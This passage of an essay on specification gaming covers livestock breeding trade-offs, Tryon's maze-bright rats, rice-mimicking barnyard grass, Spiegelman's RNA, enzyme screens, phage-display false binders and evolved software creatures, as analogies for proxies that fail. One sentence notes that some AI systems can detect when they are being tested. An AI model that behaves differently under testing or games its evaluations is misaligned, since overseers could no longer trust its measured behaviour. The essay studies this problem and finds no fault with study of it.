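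R₁ = i(b₁ + rb₂)/σ_I and R₂ = i(b₂ + rb₁)/σ_I

where σ_I, the standard deviation of the index, is √(b₁² + b₂² + 2rb₁b₂).

Suppose r is −0.5 and i is 1, and one standard deviation of genetic merit is worth 500 kg of milk or a calving interval 10 days shorter. The choice of weights then has these effects in one generation:

| Weight on milk | Weight on fertility | Milk yield | Calving interval |
|---|---|---|---|
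| 1 | 0 | +500 kg | 5 days longer |
| 1 | 0.5 | +433 kg | Unchanged |
| 1 | 1 | +250 kg | 5 days shorter |

Breeders can stop the decline in fertility by giving up 13% of the gain in milk, or improve fertility as fast as it had been declining by giving up half. Selecting for one trait need not worsen another that is negatively correlated with it, because some cows have good genes for both, and breeders can use the index to identify them.

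The example assumes that the breeder knows each cow's genetic merit exactly. In practice fertility is hard to measure, and the worse the records, the more gain in milk yield the breeder must give up to keep fertility steady. If nobody recorded fertility, the breeder could only guess it from milk yield, and would have to stop selecting for milk to keep fertility steady.

Selecting for a better single trait can also work. Newborn piglets tend to survive less often in larger litters. Douhard and colleagues describe an experiment that instead selected for litter size after the first part of nursing, which raised both the number of piglets born and the share that survived. A sow's number of teats may be the next limit.

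### Which harms breeders repaired

According to Groen Kennisnet, breeders of dairy cows moved much of their attention from milk to health and reproduction around 2000, when the fertility problem became apparent, and from around 2010 selection on DNA markers made it easier to improve all these traits together. Milk yields have kept rising, by about 140 kg a year since the 1970s. It is less clear whether fertility has fully recovered. Douhard and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it remained uncertain whether breeders had put enough weight on health, survival and fertility to offset the damage.

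Chickens provide clearer examples of breeders correcting such problems. In tibial dyschondroplasia, a mass of cartilage forms at the top of the shin bone where there should be hard bone. It affected 47.5% of birds in a commercial strain from 1991 and 1.2% in a strain that had bred at random since 1957. Breeders selected against the disorder, and Riber and Wurtz report that it is now less common. They draw a similar conclusion about ascites. Deaths also seem to have fallen. In the 1991 strain, 9.7% of birds died by 42 days of age, whereas about 3% of the Ross 308 birds in the recent Danish study died before slaughter at 34 days. This comparison is rough because the birds differed in age and housing.

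*Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding* (2023) is by Neeteson, Avendaño and colleagues, who all work for Aviagen, the company that breeds the Ross 308. They write that breeders now record more than 40 measurements on each bird in their core flocks, including gait and heart health, and conclude that modern birds combine good health and welfare with high productivity. The surveys of lameness do not support such a positive view. Pasternack reports in *Notes on Progress* that selection since about 1990 has cut several leg defects to nearly zero, but a chicken can walk badly for many other reasons, including infected bones and a breast so heavy that the bird has to change its gait to keep its balance.

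New disorders have also appeared, such as "wooden breast", in which hard connective tissue replaces dead muscle fibres. It is more common in high-yielding strains, and one comparison found less of it in a slower-growing strain than in three fast-growing ones. A selection index protects only the traits included in it, and breeders could not include wooden breast before they knew it existed.

Selecting chickens against tibial dyschondroplasia and high blood pressure in the lungs also slowed their growth. According to *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* (2018), a bird that took 56 days to reach 2.2 kg, instead of about 35, would need 27% more feed energy. A breeding company that sells to farmers on thin margins has little reason to breed slower-growing birds unless someone further along the supply chain pays for it.

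Most of the harms that persist cost producers little. Producers earn nothing from a chicken that dies, but they can usually sell a lame one that reaches slaughter weight. They still have some incentive to prevent lameness, since *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* (2026) cites evidence that slaughterhouses reject more carcasses from flocks that walk badly. Hunger in the parent birds costs producers even less, because restricting feed saves money and keeps the birds fertile.

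Slower-growing strains are already on sale. They walk better, and the birds kept for breeding need less severe feed restriction. They make up an estimated 29% of chicken production in Denmark, so some buyers do pay the higher price. The obstacle for the other 71% is mostly cost.

Sometimes the industry works around a harm instead of fixing it. Male turkeys bred for heavy muscle became so large that they injured the hens when mating. Breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination, which let them keep selecting for weight.

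### Flat-faced dogs

Pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs have short muzzles because people like the look. Breeding shortened the bones of the face more than the soft tissue inside it, so the palate and the lining of the nose crowd a smaller airway. Many of these dogs also have narrow nostrils. Some snore and tire quickly, and the worst affected struggle to breathe even at rest. A 2025 argument about AI also mentions these breeds.

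Pasternack rightly attributes pugs' breathing difficulties only "in part" to breeding for a squashed snout. Breeding for appearance is the main cause, but dogs with equally flat faces differ in how well they breathe, and being overweight makes the problem worse. Breeders who valued looks also had little reason to reject dogs with narrow nostrils, so the defect stayed in the breed even though they could have selected against it.

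In flat-faced dogs, the harm is more closely tied to the wanted trait than in dairy cows. A breeder can look for cows that are both fertile and productive, but a very short muzzle leaves the airway too little room. Selecting for open nostrils and easy breathing should help within a breed. Beyond some point, the breeder would have to accept a longer face, which buyers who choose pugs for their flat faces may not want.

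### "Yields go up reliably every year"

A reader of *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* wrote that breeders ignore both the effects animals have on each other and the ways genes interact, but that the breeders' "dumb simple selection methods" still bring all the improvement they are supposed to.

The reader is largely right about the selected traits. The essay itself mentions that milk output per cow in the US doubled between 1905 and 1965 and had doubled again by the time of writing. In the Alberta comparison, chickens from 2005 weighed more than four times as much as those from 1957. Douhard and colleagues report that most vertebrate selection experiments lasting more than 30 generations have found no limit to growth, egg production or litter size. These results count against the expectation that selection on a simple measure will normally collapse.

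Counting only yield overlooks whether the animals could walk or conceive, because yield would have kept rising either way. Some of the gains also depended on people compensating for the damage from selection, by artificially inseminating turkeys and restricting the feed of meat chickens' parents. Breeders have since added health and fertility to their goals because selecting for production alone had become too expensive, and yields kept rising afterwards.

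The results of simple selection also depend on which trait the breeder picks. Another reader in the same discussion tells of a Swedish researcher who tried to raise wheat yields by planting only the biggest kernels. Within five generations, each stalk bore just six giant kernels. The reader gives no source, so the story may not be true, but a negative genetic correlation between kernel size and number would produce such a result.

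## Rats, chickens and weeds that passed a test without the trait

Breeders who selected chickens for growth and cows for milk got more of both. When psychologists bred rats to run a maze, the rats' scores improved enormously, but their general learning ability, which people took the scores to indicate, apparently did not.

### Rats bred for few or many errors

Robert Tryon, a psychologist at the University of California, began the best-known of these experiments in 1927 to test whether rats inherit their ability to learn a maze. His maze had 17 blind alleys and food at the end. Each rat ran it 19 times, and its score was the number of times it entered a blind alley across all runs. A mechanical device delivered the rats into the maze so nobody had to handle them, and an electric recorder counted the errors.

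Tryon (1942) reports in *Individual Differences* that he started with 142 unselected rats and bred the "bright" ones, which made few errors, separately from the "dull" ones, which made many. Hall (1951), in *The Genetics of Behavior*, quotes his rule of mating the brightest rats from the brightest litters and the dullest from the dullest. The two lines differed little in the first generation of offspring, but by the seventh their scores hardly overlapped. Tryon carried on for at least eighteen generations, but selection after the seventh had almost no effect.

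A later experiment led some readers to doubt that the lines differed genetically. In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode told students that some rats were "maze-bright" and others "maze-dull". They had assigned the labels at random, but the rats labelled bright did slightly better. *Tryon's Rat Experiment* argues that this effect was far smaller than the gap between Tryon's lines, and that students' expectations could not have influenced a test that a machine ran and scored. There is also no obvious reason why an effect of expectation would grow over seven generations.

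The error count was very consistent. Tryon compared each rat's errors on odd-numbered runs with its errors on even-numbered runs and calculated a reliability of 0.99, where 1 would mean that the count ranked the rats with perfect consistency. When rats relearned the maze six to eight months later, their new scores correlated with the old ones at about 0.8. Tryon thought the differences among rats were as consistent as those that intelligence tests find among people. But he knew that a reliable score can measure something narrower than its name implies, so he advised psychologists to avoid terms such as "maze ability" and to name the exact measurement instead, such as the number of wrong turns in a given maze over a given number of runs.

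### What the bright rats were better at

The earliest evidence came from rats that nobody had selected for maze running. Tryon ran 141 rats through his maze and then through a second, similar one with 20 blind alleys, and their error counts correlated at 0.77. Psychologists at Stanford found lower correlations, about 0.6, between a maze on the floor and two raised ones. They found no correlation between maze errors and either success at opening a problem box or learning to choose a lit or dark passage. Tryon concluded that rats have "numerous learning abilities" and no general one.

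Uncorrelated traits can still share genes, so these figures could not show what selection had done to Tryon's lines. Finding out required testing the bright and dull rats themselves on other tasks.

L. V. Searle gave the maze-bright and maze-dull rats a broad set of tests, including other mazes and tasks in which they had to escape from water, and reported the results in a 1949 monograph, *The Organization of Hereditary Maze-Brightness and Maze-Dullness*. The bright rats were not consistently better, and Searle found no evidence that they had a greater capacity to learn. They were more motivated by food than the dull rats, less eager to escape from water and more timid in open spaces. The dull rats were afraid of the mechanical parts of the apparatus. Searle thought these differences in motivation and fear could explain the maze scores.

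Tryon had already noticed that the dull rats were more upset inside the maze and the bright ones more upset outside it. If the dull rats feared moving machinery, the equipment that made Tryon's measurements so accurate may also have caused some of the rats' errors.

The lines also relied on different cues. Isadore Krechevsky put 23 bright rats, 23 dull rats and 80 unselected ones in a box with a series of choices between a lit and a dark passage. The correct choice varied at random, so the rats could not learn a solution. Most of the bright rats developed spatial habits, such as always turning left, while most of the dull ones kept choosing by light or darkness. The unselected rats divided about evenly. If the lit passage had always been correct, the dull rats might well have learned the task faster. Tryon thought the result needed checking with rats of intermediate ability, since Krechevsky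 had compared only the extremes.

Tryon believed that the bright rats were better at forming a general sense of direction and distance in the maze. In one experiment he let 76 rats learn the maze, then removed four of its units, so that the second led straight to the seventh. The rats' errors in the rest of the maze still correlated at 0.94 with their earlier errors there. He then turned off the lights, covered the maze with a blanket and swapped units around. The correlation over the next three runs was 0.78, and it reached 0.95 by the third. These figures show only that the same rats remained the best. The correlations would have been just as high if the changes had confused every rat equally.

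*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* disputes Tryon's interpretation, arguing that rats could solve his maze without a mental map by memorizing a sequence of left and right turns, or perhaps by following the scent of earlier rats. The review also describes an experiment in which Edward Tolman, who had tried breeding rats for maze learning before Tryon, blocked a familiar route and let rats from both lines choose among new ones. About as many dull rats as bright ones took the shortcut. This is only weak evidence that the lines were equally good at finding their way, because later researchers have had little success getting rats to take such shortcuts.

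Another psychologist, W. T. Heron, repeated the selection and also obtained a bright and a dull line. Tryon reports that Heron's lines differed somewhat in a second maze but not in activity, hunger, reaction time to a shock or brain weight. So Searle's explanation may not apply to them, at least for hunger. Selecting for fewer wrong turns may have favoured different traits in different stocks, since rats can make fewer errors because they are hungrier, are calmer or prefer spatial cues.

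### Whether the maze score was gamed

Tryon wanted to know whether differences in maze errors were heritable, and his two lines showed that they were. His selection criterion matched his question, as Wade's beetle count had matched Wade's, so the criterion was not gamed.

The names of the lines suggest a more ambitious goal. Two years after Searle's monograph, Hall wrote that "intelligence as measured by maze learning" has a genetic basis. If Searle was right, Tryon's bright line would be a fairly good example of specification gaming for a breeder who wanted more intelligent rats, because a strong appetite and a lack of fear of machinery raise a rat's score without improving its ability to learn. The bright rats did learn the maze, though, and scores in similar mazes are correlated, so the line would probably have suited a breeder who only wanted rats that were good at mazes with food at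 the end.

Later work on how rats grow up casts further doubt on the labels "bright" and "dull". Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, raised bright and dull rats in three kinds of cage. The rats came from lines bred at McGill University, separate from Tryon's, though textbooks sometimes confuse the two. Enriched cages, which held many objects, improved the performance of only the dull rats, which then did as well as the bright ones. Restricted cages worsened the performance of only the bright rats, which then did as badly as the dull ones.

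So the gap appeared only among rats raised in ordinary laboratory cages. The test may have been too easy to separate the best rats and too hard to separate the worst, which could have hidden differences between the lines. But the results still show that a "dull" line need not perform badly in every environment, even if the difference between the lines is genetic.

### Chickens and rats bred for weak stress responses

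W. B. Gross and Paul Siegel of Virginia Tech bred chickens by how strongly they reacted to social stress. Chickens fight to establish a rank order when they meet strangers, and the stress raises the level of the hormone corticosterone in their blood. Gross and Siegel selected one line for a large rise in corticosterone and another for a small rise. The lines diverged as intended, so the line with the small rise could easily have been taken for a breed that resists stress in general.

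When the researchers exposed both lines to a stressor that did not involve other birds, the lines' hormone responses no longer differed. The adrenal glands, which release corticosterone, respond to many kinds of stress, so if selection had simply made them less productive, the low-response line should have produced less of the hormone in both tests. Selection therefore probably changed an earlier step, somewhere between meeting a strange bird and the signal to the adrenal glands. Siegel concluded that selection had changed how the birds perceived the social situation.

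That is a reasonable inference, but birds in the low-response line might instead have started fewer fights or attracted fewer attacks, and so had less to be stressed about. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare birds that had been through equally severe fights.

The disease results are also evidence against calling either line hardier. Broadly, the high-response chickens resisted some bacteria and parasites better, while the low-response chickens resisted some viruses better, so which line stayed healthier on a farm would depend on the infections there.

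Selection on a single stressor can also have broad effects. *Identification of SNPs Associated with Stress Response Traits* describes two lines of Japanese quail that researchers have bred since the 1980s for a high or low corticosterone response to being held still. The low-response quail produce about a third less of the hormone than the high-response ones. They are also less fearful, more sociable and heavier, and they lay more eggs. Because there is only one line of each kind, some of these differences could be due to chance. Still, this test seems to have worked better for breeding generally calmer quail than Gross and Siegel's would have for breeding calm chickens.

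For a breeder seeking general resistance to stress, the test used on the chickens does not match the intended use. The low-response birds did produce less of the hormone in the situation that Gross and Siegel tested, and would presumably do so in a farm flock where unfamiliar birds kept meeting. The criterion fails only for other kinds of stress. Any loss of resistance to a particular infection would be a side effect.

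Hall bred rats for a different sign of stress. He placed each rat in a brightly lit circular enclosure for two minutes a day over 12 days and counted the days on which it urinated or defecated, which frightened rats tend to do. The 145 founders averaged 3.9 days. In the line he bred for high scores, the average rose to more than 10 days by the ninth generation, while the low-scoring line averaged less than two days in every generation.

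Hall called the second line "nonemotional", but its rats were more aggressive than the emotional ones. When Hall and a colleague put pairs of males together in a cage, 15 nonemotional rats started 326 attacks and 15 emotional ones started 68. The nonemotional rats' attacks were also about twice as severe. Rats from this line had more seizures, and worse ones, when researchers startled them with a loud blast of air. The enclosure may have measured fear well enough, since a less fearful rat could be readier to fight, but anyone who wanted a docile laboratory animal would have needed to test for aggression too.

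### Weeds that look like rice

Tryon, Gross and Siegel, and Hall all meant to change their animals, but rice farmers changed a weed without meaning to. Barnyard grass competes with rice for light and nutrients and can reduce the harvest by as much as 50 to 70%, according to *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species as weed and orphan crop*. Farmers have pulled it out by hand for centuries. A weeder has to decide quickly which seedlings to pull and can easily miss a weed that looks like rice. That weed survives and sets seed, so the next generation contains more plants like it.

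Suppose a weeder pulls 90% of the barnyard grass that spreads sideways but only half of the grass that grows upright like rice. An upright plant is five times as likely to survive as a sprawling one. If 1% of the weeds are upright at first, and each plant's offspring resemble it, the proportion rises to about 5% after one season, 20% after two, 56% after three and 86% after four. Seeds that lie dormant in the soil would slow this down.

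More diligent weeding can make the resemblance spread faster. If the weeder pulls 99% of the spreading plants but misses half of the upright ones, upright plants are 50 times as likely to survive. There would be fewer weeds that season, but about a third of the survivors would be upright. A weeder could remove the advantage by checking a feature that does not depend on how the plant grows, such as the ligule, a small membrane where the leaf blade meets the stem. Rice has a ligule and barnyard grass does not.

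*Hiding in plain sight*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a 2019 study in which Ye and colleagues looked for genetic evidence of this process. They compared rice-like and ordinary barnyard grass from the Yangtze River basin. In the rice-like plants, the side shoots, or tillers, grow at a small angle to the main stem, which gives the seedlings the upright shape of young rice. The genomes indicate that these plants split off from the ordinary kind as recently as 1,000 years ago, and that their population was then small for a time.

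Ye and colleagues also found signs of selection in stretches of DNA containing 87 genes that may affect the plant's shape. One of them, LAZY1, is known to control the angle of the tillers. Some of the 87 may not have contributed, because selection on one gene also leaves traces in its neighbours. The genomes alone cannot show what caused the selection. Upright growth might also help a weed reach the light in a dense stand of rice, but hand weeding better explains why the resemblance is so close in seedlings, which farmers are most likely to inspect.

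Barnyard grass acquired its camouflage because the upright plants left seed while the spreading ones died. The plant does not intend to deceive anyone and, unlike some AI systems, cannot detect when it is being tested. Writers often describe it as if it had a plan. Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) says that the grass acquired the "skill" of camouflage to evade eradication, and another account, *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, casts humans as the "predator or dupe". Longjiang Fan, a crop scientist who worked on the Zhejiang study, calls the process "unintentional selection similar to domestication".

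Of the cases so far, this one best fits the definition of specification gaming. The farmer's goal is a field without barnyard grass, but the criterion for leaving a plant alone is that it looks like rice. An upright shape gets the weed past the inspection without helping the farmer. Waiting would reveal the difference, because barnyard grass is easy to recognize once it flowers, but by then it has been competing with the rice for weeks.

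Biologists call this kind of resemblance Vavilovian mimicry, after the Soviet plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov. He based the idea on his observations of rye and oats, as Williams recounts in *Genomics Reveals How Humans Can Inadvertently Drive Plant Mimicry*. Vavilov argued that rye began as a weed in wheat fields and came to resemble wheat as farmers removed the plants that looked different. Rye ended up with large grains that stay on the stalk until harvest, and farmers began to plant it as a crop in places where wheat grew badly.

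## RNA and enzymes selected in the test tube

Tryon could not be sure whether his bright rats were hungrier, calmer or better at finding their way. Researchers who select molecules can be more certain what they have selected, because they add every ingredient, set the timing of every step and can sequence whatever survives. Even so, they regularly end up with some molecules that score well for reasons they did not intend.

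### Spiegelman's RNA

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria and carries its genes as RNA. An enzyme called Qβ replicase copies that RNA. By 1965 Sol Spiegelman's laboratory at the University of Illinois had purified the enzyme and used it to make infectious viral RNA in a test tube. Each copy could serve as a template for more copies, so the RNA could evolve outside living cells.

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen to viral RNA if it only had to multiply as fast as possible. They mixed the RNA with replicase and RNA building blocks, waited 20 minutes, and moved 8% of the solution to a fresh tube with new enzyme and building blocks. They did this 74 times, gradually shortening the wait.

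| Transfers | Time for copying | State of the RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 13 | 20 minutes | No new infectious RNA after the 4th, no full-length RNA by the 9th |
| 14–29 | 15 minutes | Shorter again by the 30th |
| 30–38 | 10 minutes | One main size instead of two by the 38th |
| 39–52 | 7 minutes | Still shrinking |
| 53–74 | 5 minutes | 83% of the original length gone |

The replicase copies RNA one building block at a time, so it finishes a short chain sooner. Only a finished copy can serve as a template before the next transfer. If a short molecule leaves ten times as many descendants between transfers as a full-length one, it can go from one in a million to half the population in six transfers. Mills and colleagues shortened the time between transfers because, as the RNA replicated faster, 20 minutes would have let slower molecules catch up.

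Most of the viral RNA was useless in the tube because it coded for the virus's coat, which no longer mattered, and for part of the replicase, which the researchers supplied. The RNA still needed the sequences that let the replicase recognize it, and random fragments of the viral RNA could not complete a round of copying.

Shortness explains only part of the gain in speed. The final molecule was 17% of the original length, so the same amount of RNA synthesis yielded about six times as many molecules. Synthesis was also 2.6 times as fast, and together these factors give the 15-fold increase that Mills and colleagues report. They suggest that the replicase also worked more efficiently with the new molecule.

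Popular accounts often exaggerate the shrinkage. *Viruses and Evolution*, which calls the experiment "Spiegelman's Monster", says the RNA fell from 4,217 building blocks to 218 in 74 generations, a loss of 95%. But the molecular weight in the 1967 paper, about 170,000, corresponds to roughly 500 building blocks. The figure of 218 probably belongs to a different RNA that Spiegelman's laboratory sequenced later. Measured against the modern figure for the full length, 500 would be a loss of about 88%, so the original 83% is only approximate. The 74 also counts transfers, each of which spanned several generations. Each transfer diluted the RNA 12.5-fold, so the RNA had to double between three and four times to keep its concentration steady.

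Mills and colleagues wrote that one could have expected the result, and they had chosen the short intervals to favour the first molecules completed. They also wanted a shortened RNA because it would help them find the sequences that the replicase recognizes, and because it bound the enzyme tightly without producing viruses, so it might interfere with an infection. Their criterion matched their goal, so this was not specification gaming. The same experiment would be a clear case of it for a laboratory that wanted infectious RNA but judged its success by the amount of RNA, because yields would have risen while the product was useless from the fifth transfer on.

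In *Protein engineering* (2026), a status report on the field, Chang Liu describes the experiment as a forerunner of using evolution to engineer molecules. Later experiments produced RNA that could replicate despite ethidium bromide, a dye that normally interferes with copying.

### "You get what you screen for"

In directed evolution, researchers breed enzymes much as farmers breed hens. They introduce random mutations into an enzyme's gene and put the mutated genes into bacteria, each of which makes its own version of the enzyme. They test thousands of versions, keep the genes of the best, and repeat the process with those genes. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing the method, and the rule "you get what you screen for" is closely associated with her laboratory.

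Researchers often screen for something that is easier to measure than what they want. To test enzymes that split esters, a large class of compounds, many laboratories use 4-nitrophenyl esters, which release a yellow dye when they break. But *Statistical Evaluation of HTS Assays for Enzymatic Hydrolysis of β-Keto Esters* points out that these esters have no industrial use and break more easily than ordinary ones, so the enzyme that scores best may do worse on the compound researchers care about. It also cites a 2008 report in which bovine serum albumin, a common blood protein, rapidly broke down a test compound of this kind.

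P450 BM3, a bacterial enzyme that adds oxygen to other molecules, is a better example of gaming. It takes the electrons it needs from a helper molecule, NADPH. Because a machine can easily measure how fast NADPH is used up, researchers often use that rate to estimate how much product the enzyme makes. But a P450 enzyme can also waste the electrons, for instance by making hydrogen peroxide, or use them to make the wrong product.

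*A 96-multiplex capillary electrophoresis screening platform for product based evolution* compares a screen for NADPH consumption with one that measures the product itself. The variant that consumed NADPH fastest, A328N, used it less efficiently than the original enzyme and made more of an unwanted side product. (The paper gives the loss of efficiency as "0.27-fold", which could mean a fall of 27% or to 27%.) After a second round of testing, only 4 of the 14 variants that had passed the NADPH screen carried the useful mutation, F87V, compared with all the variants that had passed the product screen.

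The NADPH screen found F87V, the best enzyme, so a careful laboratory would still have identified it, but more slowly. A laboratory that simply took the top scorer would have chosen A328N, whose high score came partly from wasting NADPH.

Directed evolution also has side effects. *Reverse evolution leads to genotypic incompatibility despite functional and active site convergence* describes an enzyme that breaks down phosphotriesters, a group that includes some pesticides. When researchers selected the enzyme for splitting a different compound, its ability to break down phosphotriesters fell about 10,000-fold, although they had not selected against it. They didn't need the old activity, but anyone who wanted an enzyme that could do both jobs would have had to test for both.

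### Peptides that bind to the dish

Phage display is a way to find peptides, short chains of amino acids, that bind to a chosen target such as a protein on cancer cells. George Smith of the University of Missouri first described the technique in 1985 and shared the 2018 Nobel Prize with Arnold. Researchers start with up to a billion different phages (viruses that infect bacteria), each of which displays its own peptide on its surface and carries the DNA for that peptide inside (Bakhshinejad and Kjaer, 2025, *On the origin of non-specific binders*).

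Researchers fix the target to a surface, usually a plastic dish, add the phages and wash away those that don't stick. They release the remaining phages, let them multiply in bacteria and repeat the procedure, typically for several rounds. Finally, they sequence the survivors' DNA to identify the displayed peptides.

Researchers select the phages that remain in the dish after washing, which can include phages that stick to something other than the target. Peptides rich in certain amino acids, especially tryptophan, stick to polystyrene, the usual plastic. Other peptides stick to the albumin or milk protein that researchers use to cover bare plastic, or to the molecules that hold the target in place.

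Vodnik, Zager and colleagues (2011), in *Phage Display*, found plastic-binding peptides in the literature that had been reported as binders to unrelated targets. The peptide FHENWPS (each letter stands for an amino acid) had turned up in searches for binders to cellulose, an HIV protein and several other targets, and Vodnik and colleagues suspect that it sticks to plastic. Some research groups had recognized that their peptides bound to plastic, while others claimed that theirs bound specifically to the target. Bakhshinejad once isolated a peptide from a search on colon cancer cells, and later tests showed that it bound to polystyrene.

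Plastic binders are a clear case of specification gaming. The researcher wants a peptide that binds the target, but a phage can stay in the experiment just by sticking to the plastic dish. A peptide can bind both the plastic and the target, however. Vodnik and colleagues note that FHENWPS also interacts with a receptor found on several types of cell, so a peptide that binds plastic is not necessarily useless.

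### Phages that multiply fastest

In phage display, a phage can also become common by multiplying quickly between rounds of washing. If washing leaves one in ten of the phages that bind the target and one in a thousand of the others, binding gives a phage a 100-fold advantage per round. A phage that does not bind can cancel this advantage by producing 100 times as many offspring in the bacteria. Phage display thus has the unwanted effect of selecting for fast replication, which Spiegelman's laboratory selected for on purpose.

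The best-known example is a phage that displays the peptide HAIYPRH. According to Vodnik and colleagues, the peptide emerged from searches on more than 15 targets, including zinc, printing paper and mouse muscle, and from a control experiment with no target. The phage has a mutation outside the peptide's gene that makes it produce more of a protein involved in copying its DNA. It would have spread just as well with any other peptide. One group nevertheless found that HAIYPRH binds the human transferrin receptor, which carries iron into cells, and proposed using the peptide to deliver drugs.

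Matochko, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Prospective identification of parasitic sequences in phage display screens*, measured how common fast growers are. They took a widely used commercial library of about a billion peptides, each seven amino acids long, and grew it in bacteria without any target. After one round of growth, six peptides made up about 8% of the sampled phages. In a perfectly even library, each would have made up about a billionth.

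Matochko and colleagues used two sequencing methods to identify 770 fast-growing peptides. They found 85 of these in a database of published results from the same library. A random set of 770 peptides would have had a 0.4% chance of including even one from the database. An internet search found 112 more in papers, theses and patents. They estimate that about one in 20 published peptides comes from this tiny group.

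The share of published results that are false could be lower than one in 20, because many of the fast growers had passed tests showing that they bind their targets, although often weakly. Matochko and colleagues think that such peptides were selected for both binding and growth. The share could also be higher, because the estimate does not count plastic binders or fast growers outside the 770.

Before follow-up tests, most of the molecules that survive a selection may be useless. Bakhshinejad and Kjaer report that about 20,000 different peptides remained after three rounds of strict selection for binding to a single human protein. Since a protein has only a few places where a peptide can bind, they infer that most of the survivors did not bind it specifically. *Phage Display as a Promising Platform for Peptide Drug Discovery* (2026) still calls false binders the main bottleneck in phage display.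 The technique has nevertheless produced approved drugs, including romiplostim for a bleeding disorder, so researchers can often find the real binders among the false ones.

### Testing on the real target

The most direct way to avoid selecting unintended traits is to measure the desired property itself, as the product screen for P450 BM3 did. When that is too slow for thousands of variants, researchers can use a convenient test followed by a more realistic one.

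*Improved Activity of a Thermophilic Cellulase, Cel5A, from Thermotoga maritima* describes a search for an enzyme that breaks down switchgrass, a possible source of biofuel. Switchgrass is hard to handle in small wells, so the researchers first tested 20,000 variants on a soluble form of cellulose. Thirty scored more than 20% higher than the original enzyme. When the researchers purified these and compared equal amounts of enzyme, only 14 were better than the original. The other 16 may have scored well because their bacteria made more enzyme, or by luck. The researchers also tested the variants on switchgrass itself, so they did not judge them by soluble cellulose alone.

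The second test can only choose among variants that passed the first, so this approach would have missed an enzyme that was excellent on switchgrass but ordinary on soluble cellulose.

Researchers who want an enzyme to work on many compounds can test it on several at once, much as cattle breeders add fertility to a selection index. Weilbaker, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Promiscuity‐Guided Enzyme Evolution via Substrate Multiplexed Screening*, recommend this because selecting an enzyme for its activity on one compound can narrow the range of compounds it works on. In some projects, an intermediate version of the enzyme worked better on other useful compounds than the final version. Nobody knows how often this happens, because researchers notice it only if they go back and test the earlier versions.

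Testing enzymes on a mixture of compounds can also give misleading results. Weilbaker and colleagues describe a variant of tryptophan synthase, H275R, that made more of one product than its parent when several compounds competed for the enzyme. When tested on one compound at a time, it was worse than its parent at making that product and another. The mutation had damaged the enzyme's ability to use a competing compound even more, which left it freer to make the first product in the mixture. H275R might be a real improvement for use in a mixture, but the test was misleading about its use on single compounds. The result still gave the researchers a useful clue, because another mutation at the same position improved the enzyme's activity on compounds both in and outside the mixture.

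### Counter-selection and second tests

In phage display, researchers usually guard against phages that bind to the plastic dish by using counter-selection, also called negative selection. They first put the phages in a dish that contains everything except the target and discard those that stick. When the target is a type of cell, they use other types of cell instead. *PHASTpep* compares many such searches and reports that the negative selections removed many peptides that would otherwise have looked like good binders.

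Bakhshinejad and Kjaer warn that overly strict counter-selection can also remove useful peptides. It offers little protection against fast-growing phages, which need not stick to the dish especially well. Vodnik and colleagues advise against letting the phages multiply after counter-selection, because that gives the fast growers another chance to spread.

Researchers also test individual peptides after the search to confirm that they bind the target. This check fails if it shares a flaw with the search. Many laboratories use polystyrene plates for both, so a peptide that binds to the plastic can pass twice. An impurity in the target sample can cause the same problem. Vodnik and colleagues suspect that one frequently reported group of peptides binds to fragments of bacteria left over from making the target protein. If a laboratory uses the same preparation for the search and the check, these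 peptides will appear to bind the protein.

To detect fast growers, researchers can let part of the original library multiply for the same number of rounds without a target. They then divide each peptide's frequency after the real search by its frequency in this control. A peptide that reaches 1% in both has a ratio of 1 and probably became common through growth. One that reaches 1% in the search but only 0.01% in the control has a ratio of 100. Bakhshinejad and Kjaer consider this comparison very useful but say that few published studies include it.

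They also recommend running several searches in parallel, with only one round of growth in each, and keeping the peptides that appear in all of them. Repeating a search guards against chance results, but plastic binders and fast growers can turn up every time. Having fewer rounds of growth provides most of the protection against fast growers.

Matochko and colleagues prevented the competition by growing phages in separate droplets. A fast-growing phage can use up the bacteria in its own droplet but can't reach those in another, so slower phages still multiply. This kept the fast growers from taking over in a sample of about a million phages. At around 400,000 droplets per millilitre, a full library of a billion phages would need about 2.5 litres of emulsion.

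Another approach starts with a phage that multiplies slowly. In one type of library, a gene for antibiotic resistance interrupts the site where the phage starts copying part of its DNA. A phage that lost the gene would multiply faster, but the antibiotic would kill the bacteria it infected. Vodnik and colleagues describe a search in mice with tumours in which two phages had regained a working copying site through a rare exchange of DNA with other phages, while keeping the resistance gene. They outgrew the rest of the library, although the peptides they displayed had no particular affinity for the tumours.

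## Programs evolved in a computer

Selecting phages in a laboratory requires a surface for them to stick to, but researchers who evolve computer programs write the whole environment themselves, including its physics, and can repeat any test exactly. They still get programs that score well without doing what the researchers wanted.

### The breeder's procedure in software

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of designs, often random ones. Each design has a genome, a string of numbers or instructions that the computer can copy. The computer tests every design and scores it with a formula called the fitness function, which is the selection criterion. It deletes the worst designs and replaces them with copies of the best, making random changes to the copies and sometimes combining parts of two parents. The cycle repeats for tens to thousands of generations.

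In the early 1990s Karl Sims, who worked on computer graphics, evolved simulated creatures. He typically kept a population of 300 and let the best fifth survive and reproduce. If the scores were normally distributed, the selection intensity was 1.4. A hundred generations took about three hours on a parallel computer, whereas Muir needed years for six generations of hens.

Inheritance is also more reliable in software. If the test has no random element, a program copied without mutations gets the same score as its parent. An engineer usually needs only one good design, rather than a better flock as a breeder does, and takes the top scorer. A single design that exploits a flaw in the test can therefore spoil a whole run.

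Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected researchers' accounts of such flaws, along with more welcome surprises, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They compare the fitness function to a horse breeder's choice of the fastest horses, and write that experimenters often overestimate how well their score measures what they want.

### Creatures that fell over

Sims's creatures had bodies made of connected blocks and simple neural networks that controlled their joints. The bodies and networks evolved together. To get creatures that walked or crawled, Sims scored each one on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

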